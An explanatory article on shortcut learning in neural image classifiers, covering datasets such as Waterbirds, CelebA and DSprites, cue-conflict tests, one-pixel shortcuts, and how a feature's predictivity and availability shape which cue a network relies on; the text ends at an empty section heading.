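# Shortcut Features in Neural Image Classifiers: Why Networks Rely on Some Cues and Ignore Others

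## What is a shortcut feature, and what does it mean for a classifier to prefer one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "sheep". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A picture of a cow usually has several properties that go with its label, such as the animal's outline, the texture of its hide and the grass under it. Each of these is a feature, or cue. The outline stays with the cow wherever it stands, but the background changes, so a network that depends on grass may fail on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning", including a pneumonia detector that did badly on X-rays from new hospitals.

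### How training works

Training starts from a collection of images, each with its correct label. The network has two main parts. The backbone, which holds most of the adjustable numbers (the weights), turns an image into a vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

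A loss function measures how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, an even bet costs 0.69, and a confident mistake that leaves the correct label only 0.01 costs 4.6. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), aims for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

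$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss. Training uses gradient descent. For a small batch of images, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

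Developers usually set aside a random subset of the images before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. Because the split is random, the test images follow the same distribution as the training images and are called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from different conditions than the training images, such as another camera or hospital.

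Neither the loss nor the i.i.d. test measures which features a network uses. Two networks that give the same probabilities for the same images have the same loss, even if one depends on the animal and the other on the grass.

### Stars and moons

As a toy example of a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures accurately when they kept this arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to chance because it had relied on where the object was.

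People who look at the training pictures tend to assume that the task is about shape, but location gave the right label every time, just as shape did. So would a count of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the same work in The Gradient, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer location or shape. The training data give no such reason, but the claim is a little too strong because the network's architecture also matters. A footnote in the research paper points out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have used the location shortcut. The architecture, the loss and the optimisation method all make some solutions easier to learn than others. Together with the choice of training data, they make up what machine-learning researchers call the inductive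 bias.

The paper then classifies decision rules by where they work:

| Decision rule | Training images | i.i.d. test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" at any white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails |
| Go by location, or by the number of white pixels | works | works | fails once location or size varies |
| Go by shape | works | works | works |

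A network that memorises its training images is overfitting, and an i.i.d. test reveals this. But an i.i.d. test cannot distinguish a network that uses location from one that uses shape, however many images the test contains. An OOD test can, but only if it changes the relevant cue. Varying the size of the objects, for example, lowers the accuracy of a network that counts white pixels but not of one that relies on location. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that humans decide which rule is the intended one. For most real tasks, nobody can write that rule down, which is why people train a network instead.

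### Core features, shortcut features and predictivity

A core feature defines the class and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. "Spurious feature" means nearly the same thing. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), researchers often say "spurious" when the problem comes from a poorly built dataset and "shortcut" when a model easily learns to rely on the feature.

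Predictivity is how often a feature, used alone, gives the right label in the training data. For two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $z_i$ whose sign points to one class or the other, Hermann and colleagues define it as

$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \text{sign}(z_i))$$

Location and shape both have a predictivity of 1 in the star and moon pictures. Predictivity doesn't measure how easily a network can extract a feature, which the same researchers call the feature's availability.

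These definitions are informal, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information once the system is in use. The location of the stars and moons is not spurious under this definition, because shape already determines the label and location adds no information, yet the network relied on location. The looser definition seems better for image classifiers, since the cue that causes trouble is often redundant in this way.

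### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them on to new backgrounds. The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and "landbird" for the rest. Water backgrounds show the ocean or a natural lake, land backgrounds a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts, which add up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues give:

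| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule could ignore the bird and answer "landbird" for a land background and "waterbird" for a water background. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images, or 95%, so the background has a predictivity of 0.95, while the bird itself has a predictivity of 1. The rule would make 240 mistakes, mislabeling every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

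Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group of test images, with one group for each combination of label and shortcut value. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. To make estimates of worst-group accuracy more reliable, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the test set, which therefore contains 642 waterbirds on land. The background rule would classify exactly 50% of the whole test set correctly. The average accuracies they report are higher than the unweighted ones because they weight each group by its share of the skewed training set.

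In 2019, a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on Waterbirds by ERM fitted every training image, including those in the small groups. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training set, its 40% error rate lowers the average by less than half a point. A network that used only the background would have scored zero in that group, so this one also used the bird to some extent.

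The 60% figure depends on how the network is trained. The same architecture had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after a single pass through the data, and *ExMap* reports 76.8% for a ResNet-50 trained by ERM with other settings, so worst-group figures from different papers are hard to compare unless the training recipes match.

CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, is a less artificial case. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. The ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy was 41.1% in the worst of these four groups.

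Gender predicts the label less well here than the background does in Waterbirds. A rule that calls every woman blond and every man not blond is right on just 55% of the training images, while answering "not blond" every time is right on 85%. Gender still shifts the odds, since 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men. Other features also correlate with blond hair. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports wavy hair in 46% of blond people and 29% of the others, and much lower rates of hats and baldness among blond people. A low score on blond men is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier relies on gender.

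### Present, represented, used

We need different evidence to show that a feature is in the image, that the network represents it, and that the network uses it, though these claims are easy to confuse.

Presence is a fact about the data. The table of Waterbirds counts establishes that the background predicts the label, with no network involved.

A network represents a feature if one can read the feature off its internal activations. The standard test is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, collects its activations $h$ for many images, and fits a single linear layer, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, to predict the feature from them. If the probe does well on new images, the activations contain information about the feature, but the network may not depend on it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) decoded shape and texture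 even from untrained networks with random weights, and found that training enhances the feature that the labels follow and suppresses others. A probe can also pick out a direction in the activations that plays no part in the network's computation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found this for probes fitted by plain least squares, which decoded their target well but failed when the researchers intervened on the network.

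A classifier uses a feature if the feature causally affects its answer, which can be tested by changing the feature, leaving the rest of the image alone and seeing whether the answer changes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with the Waterbirds dataset. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of the data, starting each time from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then tested each network on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

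| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the "always matches" row was trained only on images whose background matched the bird. With backgrounds present, its accuracy in its worst group was 38.4%, and with the backgrounds removed, the same weights reached 94%. So the network represented the bird well enough to decide the label, but the background overrode the bird when the two pointed to different labels.

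The grey-only row suggests that worst-group accuracy is not a direct measure of shortcut use. That network saw no water in its Waterbirds training, so it could not have learned there that water goes with waterbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary backgrounds, about the same as the network trained on the 95% data, presumably because the unfamiliar scenery confused it. Attributing a low score to a learned correlation therefore requires a control. The 50% row is a good one, because backgrounds were random in training and the worst group reached 91.9%.

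The opposite intervention removes the bird. In 1,000 test images, *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) painted the image's average colour over the segments that a trained Waterbirds model normally used. Accuracy stayed above 90% in two of the four groups but dropped to 30% and 35% in the others, well below the 50% expected from guessing, as one would expect if the model were relying on the background. The figures are rough, because the segments came from the model's own preprocessing and a painted-over patch may still show the bird's outline.

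Later work also qualifies the idea that core features come through training unharmed. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, split a network into a feature extractor $f$ and a classifier $c$ on top of it. They trained one network on clean data, where the shortcut does not predict the label, and one on skewed data, where it does. Then they trained a new classifier on clean data on top of the skewed extractor. If the extractor had kept everything about the core feature, the error on clean test images should return to that of the clean network. They call the part that does not come back core feature forgetting:

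$$\text{er}(c^{c,f^s}, f^s) - \text{er}(c^c, f^c)$$

The superscripts $c$ and $s$ stand for clean and skewed training, and $c^{c,f^s}$ is the new classifier. The researchers extended the method to blocks of layers and applied it to Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of small images with watermarks. Shallow layers contributed to the loss mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers mostly by forgetting core features. No single block accounted for the whole loss. A network can therefore represent a feature more or less well, and a shortcut in the training data can worsen that representation as well as leave it unused.

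### What preference means

A classifier prefers one feature over another if that feature determines its answer when the two point to different labels. We can't tell which feature a classifier prefers from a photo of a mallard on a lake, because the bird and the background point to the same label. Researchers call an image whose features point to different labels a cue-conflict image, and the small groups in Waterbirds consist of such images.

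To measure preference, Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data in which they control a core feature and a shortcut feature separately. They test the trained network on a grid of combinations of the two and measure how closely its answers follow each feature alone. The difference between these two measurements is the network's reliance on the shortcut, on a scale from −1 to +1. They then subtract the reliance of the statistically best classifier for the same data and call the result shortcut bias.

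The subtraction is needed because some reliance on a shortcut can be correct. If the core feature gives the right label only 90% of the time and the shortcut carries extra information about the label, an ideal classifier gives the shortcut some weight. In Waterbirds the bird alone determines the label, so a classifier that recognised every bird perfectly would not need the background. But when a real network is uncertain about a small or blurred bird, the background is useful evidence as long as the images keep coming from the same source.

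## Which feature does a network choose when several predict the label equally well?

When two features predict the label equally well in the training images, the loss does not favour either one. Yet networks tend to rely on the same one each time they are trained, even from different random starting weights. To find out which one, researchers train a network on images where the features agree and test it on images where they conflict. Suppose every training image of class 1 shows a red square and every training image of class 2 shows a blue circle. If the network then puts a red circle in class 1, it has relied on colour, and if it puts the red circle in class 2, it has relied on shape.

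### Reading the preference from the answers

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained convolutional networks and human volunteers to sort artificial figures, built from coloured patches, into five classes. The figure's overall shape and a second cue each predicted the class perfectly. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was a coloured patch at a particular location, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. They added test images that contained only one of the two cues. In the shape-only images the second cue was uninformative, and in the images with only the second cue the segments were scattered at random.

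Wherever the image had a meaningful shape, the researchers counted the shape's class as the correct answer. The pattern of accuracy then reveals the cue:

| Learner relies on | Cues agree | Cues conflict | Shape only | Second cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second cue | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |

The networks relied on the second cue, so they did much worse when the cues conflicted than when the cues agreed. People mostly relied on shape, though some relied on colour when it covered the whole figure.

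Malhotra and colleagues also computed how an ideal statistical learner with no prior biases would classify the images. When the cues conflicted, it split about evenly between them in three of the four experiments, but it favoured the patch in the experiment where the patch's location indicated the class. Those images showed a coloured patch at one class's location and bare background at the locations of all the other classes, which together gave stronger evidence than the shape. An unbiased network can therefore favour one cue because the test images contain more evidence for it.

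*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that conflict tests show which cue dominates when cues disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that these tests can fail to distinguish a conspicuous cue from one the network depends on. Images with a single cue help because they show whether the network can classify them without the other.

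### Why a linear probe is not enough

A linear probe can find a feature that the network represents but never uses. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). Some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes.

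How strongly a network represents a feature is also a poor guide to how much that feature matters to its output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two features of a string of ones and zeros, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on all new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. Someone looking only at those activations would have concluded that the hard feature barely mattered.

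Probes can succeed even on untrained networks, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained copy of the same network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports in a footnote that a probe recovered the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compared trained and untrained versions of DINOv3, a modern image backbone, by decoding the positions of people and animals in a scene. With trained weights, the probe explained 88% of the variance in position. On the same architecture with random weights, it explained 41% for people and 17% for animals, and a better-tuned probe raised the untrained network's figure to 66%.

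### The diagonal experiment

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues turned the agree-then-disagree method into a general test. They named it after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to check whether a person can switch sorting rules.

Suppose the images vary in colour and shape, with the same number of values for each. The combinations form a grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The training set contains only the cells on the diagonal, where colour 1 appears with shape 1, colour 2 with shape 2, and so on. Either cue therefore predicts the right label for every training image. The test images come from the whole grid, and in the off-diagonal cells the two cues predict different labels. The same method works with three cues. A small blue triangle might have scale 1, shape 2 and colour 3, so a network that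 labels it "1" has followed scale, "2" shape, and "3" colour.

For $K$ cues with $L$ values each, the accuracy of a network $f$ for cue $k$ is the share of test images on which its answer matches that cue, with every cell counting equally:

$$A_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{v} P\big(f(x_v) = v_k\big)$$

The sum runs over all cells of the grid. Each cell $v$ is a list with one value per cue, $v_k$ is its value for cue $k$, and $x_v$ is a random image from that cell.

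A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape. With three colours and three shapes, the grid has nine cells, and the network's answer matches the shape only in the three diagonal cells, where colour and shape agree. Adding more cues to the grid does not change this figure, because any other cue still agrees with colour in a third of the cells. With $L$ values per cue, the score for each cue other than colour is $1/L$. Random guessing would also give 33.3%, so a cue with that score had no influence of its own on the answers.

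The researchers applied the test to two image collections. DSprites consists of simple shapes on a black background. The researchers added colour, which brought the total to 2,949,120 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation, with three values each. UTKFace contains 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Because the gender label has only two values, every cue in this collection was given two values, so an ignored cue scores 50%. Properties other than the chosen cues varied at random.

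They trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how the patches relate. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting weights.

On DSprites, all three architectures relied most on colour, with an accuracy near 100%. In the fully connected network and the vision transformer, accuracy for the other cues fell to 33.3%, so colour alone decided the answer. ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in decreasing order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, scale ranked first and the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

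No cue dominated on UTKFace to this extent, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Without ethnicity, gender came first. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks were using skin colour, which would fit the DSprites result. In practice, if ethnicity happens to match the label in a set of faces, a network may rely on it even though other cues would predict the label equally well.

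The networks classified the diagonal faces with 100% accuracy, although none of the three cues came close to 100% over the whole grid. The researchers infer that the networks may also have used an unlabelled cue, but a combination of the labelled cues could also produce similar results. A network that followed the majority of three two-valued cues would classify every diagonal image correctly and score 75% for each cue over the whole grid. The test clearly identifies a single dominant cue, but its results are harder to interpret when a network combines several.

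The rankings varied little between runs, so random starting weights do not explain them. Scimeca and colleagues attribute them to the fact that more weight settings implement simple rules, such as classifying by colour, than complex ones. The rankings also agreed across architectures, which suggests that the cause lies in the cues, at least as they appear in DSprites and UTKFace.

### Redundant features inside the network

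A year earlier, *What shapes feature representations?* had used probes to study pairs of equally predictive features. Its synthetic dataset, Trifeature, contained every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, each drawn at varying positions and angles. In one version, either shape or colour was enough to determine the label, and in another, either shape or texture was. The third feature was irrelevant in each case. The researchers trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on 4,900 images in seven classes. They then fitted probes on images in which the features varied independently, so that a probe could not infer the shape from the colour.

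In both architectures, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape was much easier to decode than texture. The researchers did not pair colour with texture, so the ranking of colour above texture is inferred from the other two results.

The order matched how well probes could decode each feature before any training. Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. The ranking was the same for an untrained ResNet-50. Random filters evidently preserve some image properties better than others, and training builds on those. The researchers suggest that probing an untrained network could predict, with little compute, which features it will use.

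Training could also make a network worse at representing the feature it relied on less, even though that feature gave the correct label for every training image. After AlexNet was trained on images in which colour and shape were redundant, shape was harder to decode from two of its layers than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, texture became harder to decode from the last convolutional layer. Shape also became harder to decode from ResNet-50 when colour was available.

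These rankings describe what networks represent, and showing what they use requires separate evidence. The same paper compared the two directly in small networks with non-visual inputs. The easy feature could be decoded fairly accurately even when it had no relation to the label, so a high probe score was weak evidence that the network used the feature. The hard feature could be decoded reliably only when behavioural tests showed that the network was using it, so a low score was more informative. The diagonal experiment provides behavioural evidence that networks favour colour over shape. It did not include texture, so the evidence for ranking shape above texture comes only from probes.

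### Size, variation and the end of a fixed ranking

In all these datasets, the researchers chose each feature's size and variability more or less incidentally. Wolff and Wolff (2022) changed both deliberately in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They drew ten features on a black background: a square, a triangle and a plus sign; banded, blocky and wavy textures; and red, green, blue and yellow circles.

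Wolff and Wolff paired ten features in all 45 possible ways and made each pair a class whose images showed both features. They divided the classes into nine datasets of five, so that every feature appeared in exactly one class per dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, with 300 images per class, and tested it on images of all 45 pairs. If the plus sign belonged to class 1 and the blue circle to class 2, and the network put an image showing both in class 1, the result counted in favor of the plus sign. A feature's score was the share of test images showing it that the network put in its class, averaged over the datasets and five training runs.

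Of the ten features, three (a shape, a texture and a colour) covered many pixels, three others covered few, and four were in between. The more pixels a feature covered, the more the networks preferred it. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the ranking reversed. Whether a feature was a colour, a shape or a texture made no consistent difference.

With the pixel counts held constant, three other changes lowered the preference for a feature:

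- **Variation.** The more the hue of the blue circle varied from image to image, the less often it won.
- **Overlap.** Shifting the blue circle's colour towards green lowered the preference for both the blue and the green circle.
- **Lower presence.** The blue circle also lost ground when it was missing from some of the training images of its class.

Wolff and Wolff summarise this as signal minus noise, with pixel count as the signal and the three other factors as the noise. The formula has no units or weights, so it gives the direction of each effect but cannot predict whether a network will rely on a large, variable feature or a small, constant one.

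The swap undermines the claim that networks prefer colour or texture as such. If making a feature larger is enough to reverse its rank, a ranking from one dataset describes the features as drawn in that dataset. On DSprites, for example, colour fills the whole object, while information about shape lies along the edge. Networks may prefer colour there as much because of its area as because of anything special about colour. Wolff and Wolff raise the same objection to the reported preference for texture in networks trained on ImageNet.

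Area does not explain every result. In Trifeature the texture fills the whole object, just as the colour does, yet shape was easier to decode than texture. Perhaps the textures varied more or overlapped more than the shapes, but the 2020 experiments did not measure either. The pairings experiment is also limited to one architecture and simple drawings. It shows that no type of feature wins regardless of how it is drawn, but type may still matter.

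### One pixel against the rest of the image

A network can rely on a single pixel over everything else in a photograph, so the number of pixels a feature covers does not determine which feature the network chooses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found this in *One-Pixel Shortcut* while working on "unlearnable examples", images altered so that a network trained on them fails on ordinary images, as a way to protect photographs from unauthorised use. They changed one of the 1,024 pixels in each training image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the same position and colour for all images of a class.

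A ResNet-18 trained on the unaltered photographs classified 94.01% of the test images correctly. One trained on the altered photographs classified only 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, changing one of the 50,176 pixels in each training image reduced the same architecture's accuracy from 76.18% to 9.68%.

The researchers also ran a conflict test in which they added the pixel change computed for one image to a different image. The network chose the class that went with the pixel 72.43% of the time, while a network trained on ordinary photographs did so 9.82% of the time, which is chance level. The first figure may understate the preference, because adding the change to a different image usually did not give the pixel exactly the colour seen in training.

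The pixel was carefully chosen. For each class, Wu and colleagues searched all 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours, such as pure red or black, for the combination that maximised

$$G_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\text{Var}[d]}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the original pixel and the new colour, added up over the red, green and blue channels, and the average and variance run over the images of class $k$. A high score means that the change is large and about equally large in every image. Weaker versions of the shortcut show how much this choice matters:

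| Change to each training image | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.01% |
| Position and colour from the search, fixed for each class | 15.56% |
| Random position and colour, fixed for each class | 50.67% (average of ten runs) |
| Position from the search, random colours | 46.22% |
| Colour fixed for each class, varying positions | 85.34% |

Every altered version changes exactly one pixel, so pixel count cannot explain the spread from 15.56% to 85.34%. Varying the pixel's position or colour weakens the shortcut, which is consistent with the effect of variation in the pairings experiment. Even a constant pixel is a weaker shortcut when its colour contrasts little with the pixel it replaced. This suggests that any measure of signal should include contrast as well as area.

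Tests with data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, support the same conclusion. Cutout blanks out a random square, which lowers the pixel's presence by removing it from some images. Accuracy on unaltered images recovered to 61.68% with Cutout and to 71.18% with RandAugment, which applies random changes of colour and geometry. Pixel count still had an effect, as accuracy with RandAugment fell to 46.45% when the shortcut had two pixels and to 34.66% when it had three.

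The network probably didn't favour the pixel only because the photographs were hard to classify, which made the pixel the more reliable cue in practice. Wolff and Wolff ran a similar experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their ResNet-20 recognised 99.55% of the digits when it was trained on digits alone. They then added one pixel to each training image, at a location that depended on the class. The resulting network could no longer classify the digits accurately without the pixel, even though the digits cover far more of the image.

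Next they made the digits more uniform by keeping only those closest to the average for their class, as measured by the activations of a network trained on ordinary MNIST. They then trained a new network with the pixel still in place. The fewer unusual digits remained, the better the new network did on digits alone. With training digits within 5% of the average, it classified the standard MNIST test digits fairly accurately, and its accuracy on the pixel alone dropped, even though the pixel and the size of the digits had not changed. At intermediate levels of variation, the network did well when digit and pixel appeared together but could not classify either accurately alone, so it seems to have learned a combination of the two.

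The two lines of work fit together if a feature's size matters relative to its variation. In the pairings experiment, the features were about equally uniform, so the network relied on the larger ones. A handwritten seven may be narrow or wide, with or without a crossbar, and a dog in a photograph varies far more. A network can rely on a single pixel instead of either one if the pixel always has the same colour and position. By this account, the variation in real objects makes a network less likely to rely on them when a constant mark also happens to go with the label. But neither study measured size and variation on a common scale, so the account cannot yet predict how much variation cancels out how many pixels.

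The network that relied on the pixel still learned something about the rest of the image. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, froze a ResNet-18 trained on the one-pixel data and fitted a new last layer to 5,000 unaltered photographs. Accuracy was 47.70% at the best point in training, compared with 35.97% when the same procedure was applied to an untrained network. The trained network's original last layer had made almost no use of this information. The information was also limited, since 47.70% is only about half the accuracy that the same architecture reaches when it trains on the photographs without the pixel.

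## When does a network choose a less reliable feature over a more reliable one?

Networks sometimes choose a less reliable feature over a more reliable one if it is easy enough to learn, although this lowers accuracy even on images from the same source as the training set. When two features are equally reliable, a network loses no accuracy by relying on the larger or more constant one.

### An easy feature against a harder one

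In 2020, *What shapes feature representations?* tested this with lists of 32 ones and zeros in place of images. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, the XOR of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Neither digit alone predicts the label, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute it. The researchers made the hard feature predict the label correctly 90% of the time and varied the easy feature's accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

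In one experiment, researchers trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples with two features, one easy to learn and one hard. They measured the network's reliance on each feature by randomizing the other in the test data. When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the hard one, which shows that it could learn the hard feature. But when the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.8, the network already relied more on the easy one.

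An ideal classifier would follow the more reliable feature. At these settings, following the hard feature gives 90% accuracy and following the easy feature gives 80%. The two features varied independently given the label, so they disagreed on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of examples. The hard feature was right in 18 of every 26 disagreements.

The order in which a network learns features may explain some of this. In runs where the easy feature had a predictivity of only 0.65, a linear probe could decode it from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy but could not decode the hard feature. The network learned the easy feature first. Its reliance on that feature fell as it learned the hard one, but never to chance. It ended up following the hard feature less than 80% of the time. When the easy feature was highly predictive, even a nonlinear decoder trained on 2,048 examples recovered little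 of the hard one.

The same paper found no such reversal in images of coloured, textured shapes when one feature predicted the label perfectly and another only partly. Training made the perfect feature easier to decode. The weaker feature usually became no easier to decode, and often became harder, unless it matched the perfect one at least about 90% of the time. These tests measured what the networks represented, so they are only indirect evidence of which features the networks used.

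### Separating predictivity from availability

XOR differs from a linear feature in several ways at once, so the binary experiment cannot tell us how much easier a feature has to be. In 2023, Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$:

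$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

Each feature follows a bell curve centred on $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A larger $\mu$ means less overlap between the classes and so a higher predictivity:

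$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

The number $\sigma_{sc}$ is the correlation between the two features within a class.

The network receives neither $z_s$ nor $z_c$ directly. Its input $x$ is a list of 100 numbers, made by multiplying each feature by a fixed random direction $w_i$ of length 1 and adding the results. The researchers had two ways to make a feature more available:

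- Amplification multiplies the feature by a factor $\alpha_i$, so that its contribution to the input is $\alpha_i w_i z_i$. A larger factor makes the feature account for more of the variation in the input, much as a larger object or several copies of an object would.
- Nesting passes the contribution through $\eta_i$ layers of a random network with a nonlinear function, tanh, at each layer. With $\eta_i = 0$ the feature stays explicit, and each further layer makes it harder to recover. Nesting the core feature more deeply therefore makes the shortcut relatively more available.

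In principle, neither operation destroys information, so an ideal classifier could divide by $\alpha_i$ or undo the layers and give the same answers as before. If a network's answers change, the cause is how networks learn.

Hermann and colleagues calculated each network's reliance on the shortcut from its answers to $n = 900$ combinations of the two features:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \left|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\, \text{sign}(z_{s,j})\right| - \left|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\, \text{sign}(z_{c,j})\right| \right)$$

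Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the network's prediction, coded as 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Reliance is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

### What the experiments found

Hermann and colleagues conclude that a feature's availability can override its predictivity. In their experiments, the core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the standard network had eight layers and was trained on 3,200 examples. The networks preferred the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available. They also showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. The correlation between the features was 0.6 in these runs, and the results were similar at 0.4 and 0.8.

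A bias above zero means that the network relies on the shortcut more than it should, but the core feature may still have more influence. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 and a correlation of 0.6, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Its accuracy is about 90.7%, barely better than the 90% from the core feature alone, and its reliance is about −0.67. Hermann and colleagues plot one trained network beside the optimal classifier and give its bias as 0.53. If that network belongs to the 0.85 condition, its reliance was about −0.14, so the core feature still had slightly more influence. The binary-vector experiment is therefore better evidence that a shortcut can outweigh a more reliable feature, though the amplification experiment shows more clearly that availability causes the excess reliance.

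Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. The bias also depended on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. When the two features were equally predictive but one was amplified 32 times as much as the other, tanh and ReLU both produced a larger bias than a linear function. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, was enough to create a bias. As expected, networks also favoured an explicit shortcut over a deeply nested core feature of the same amplitude.

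The researchers then represented the two numbers as images, with a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature, both placed at random. The colour of each object gave the feature's value. They trained ResNet-18 on these images, varying the circle from one to five times the size of the square. When the two features were equally predictive, the bias toward the circle grew with the circle's size, consistent with the earlier pixel-count experiments. With a circle four times the size of the square, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive.

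### What the kernel theory predicts

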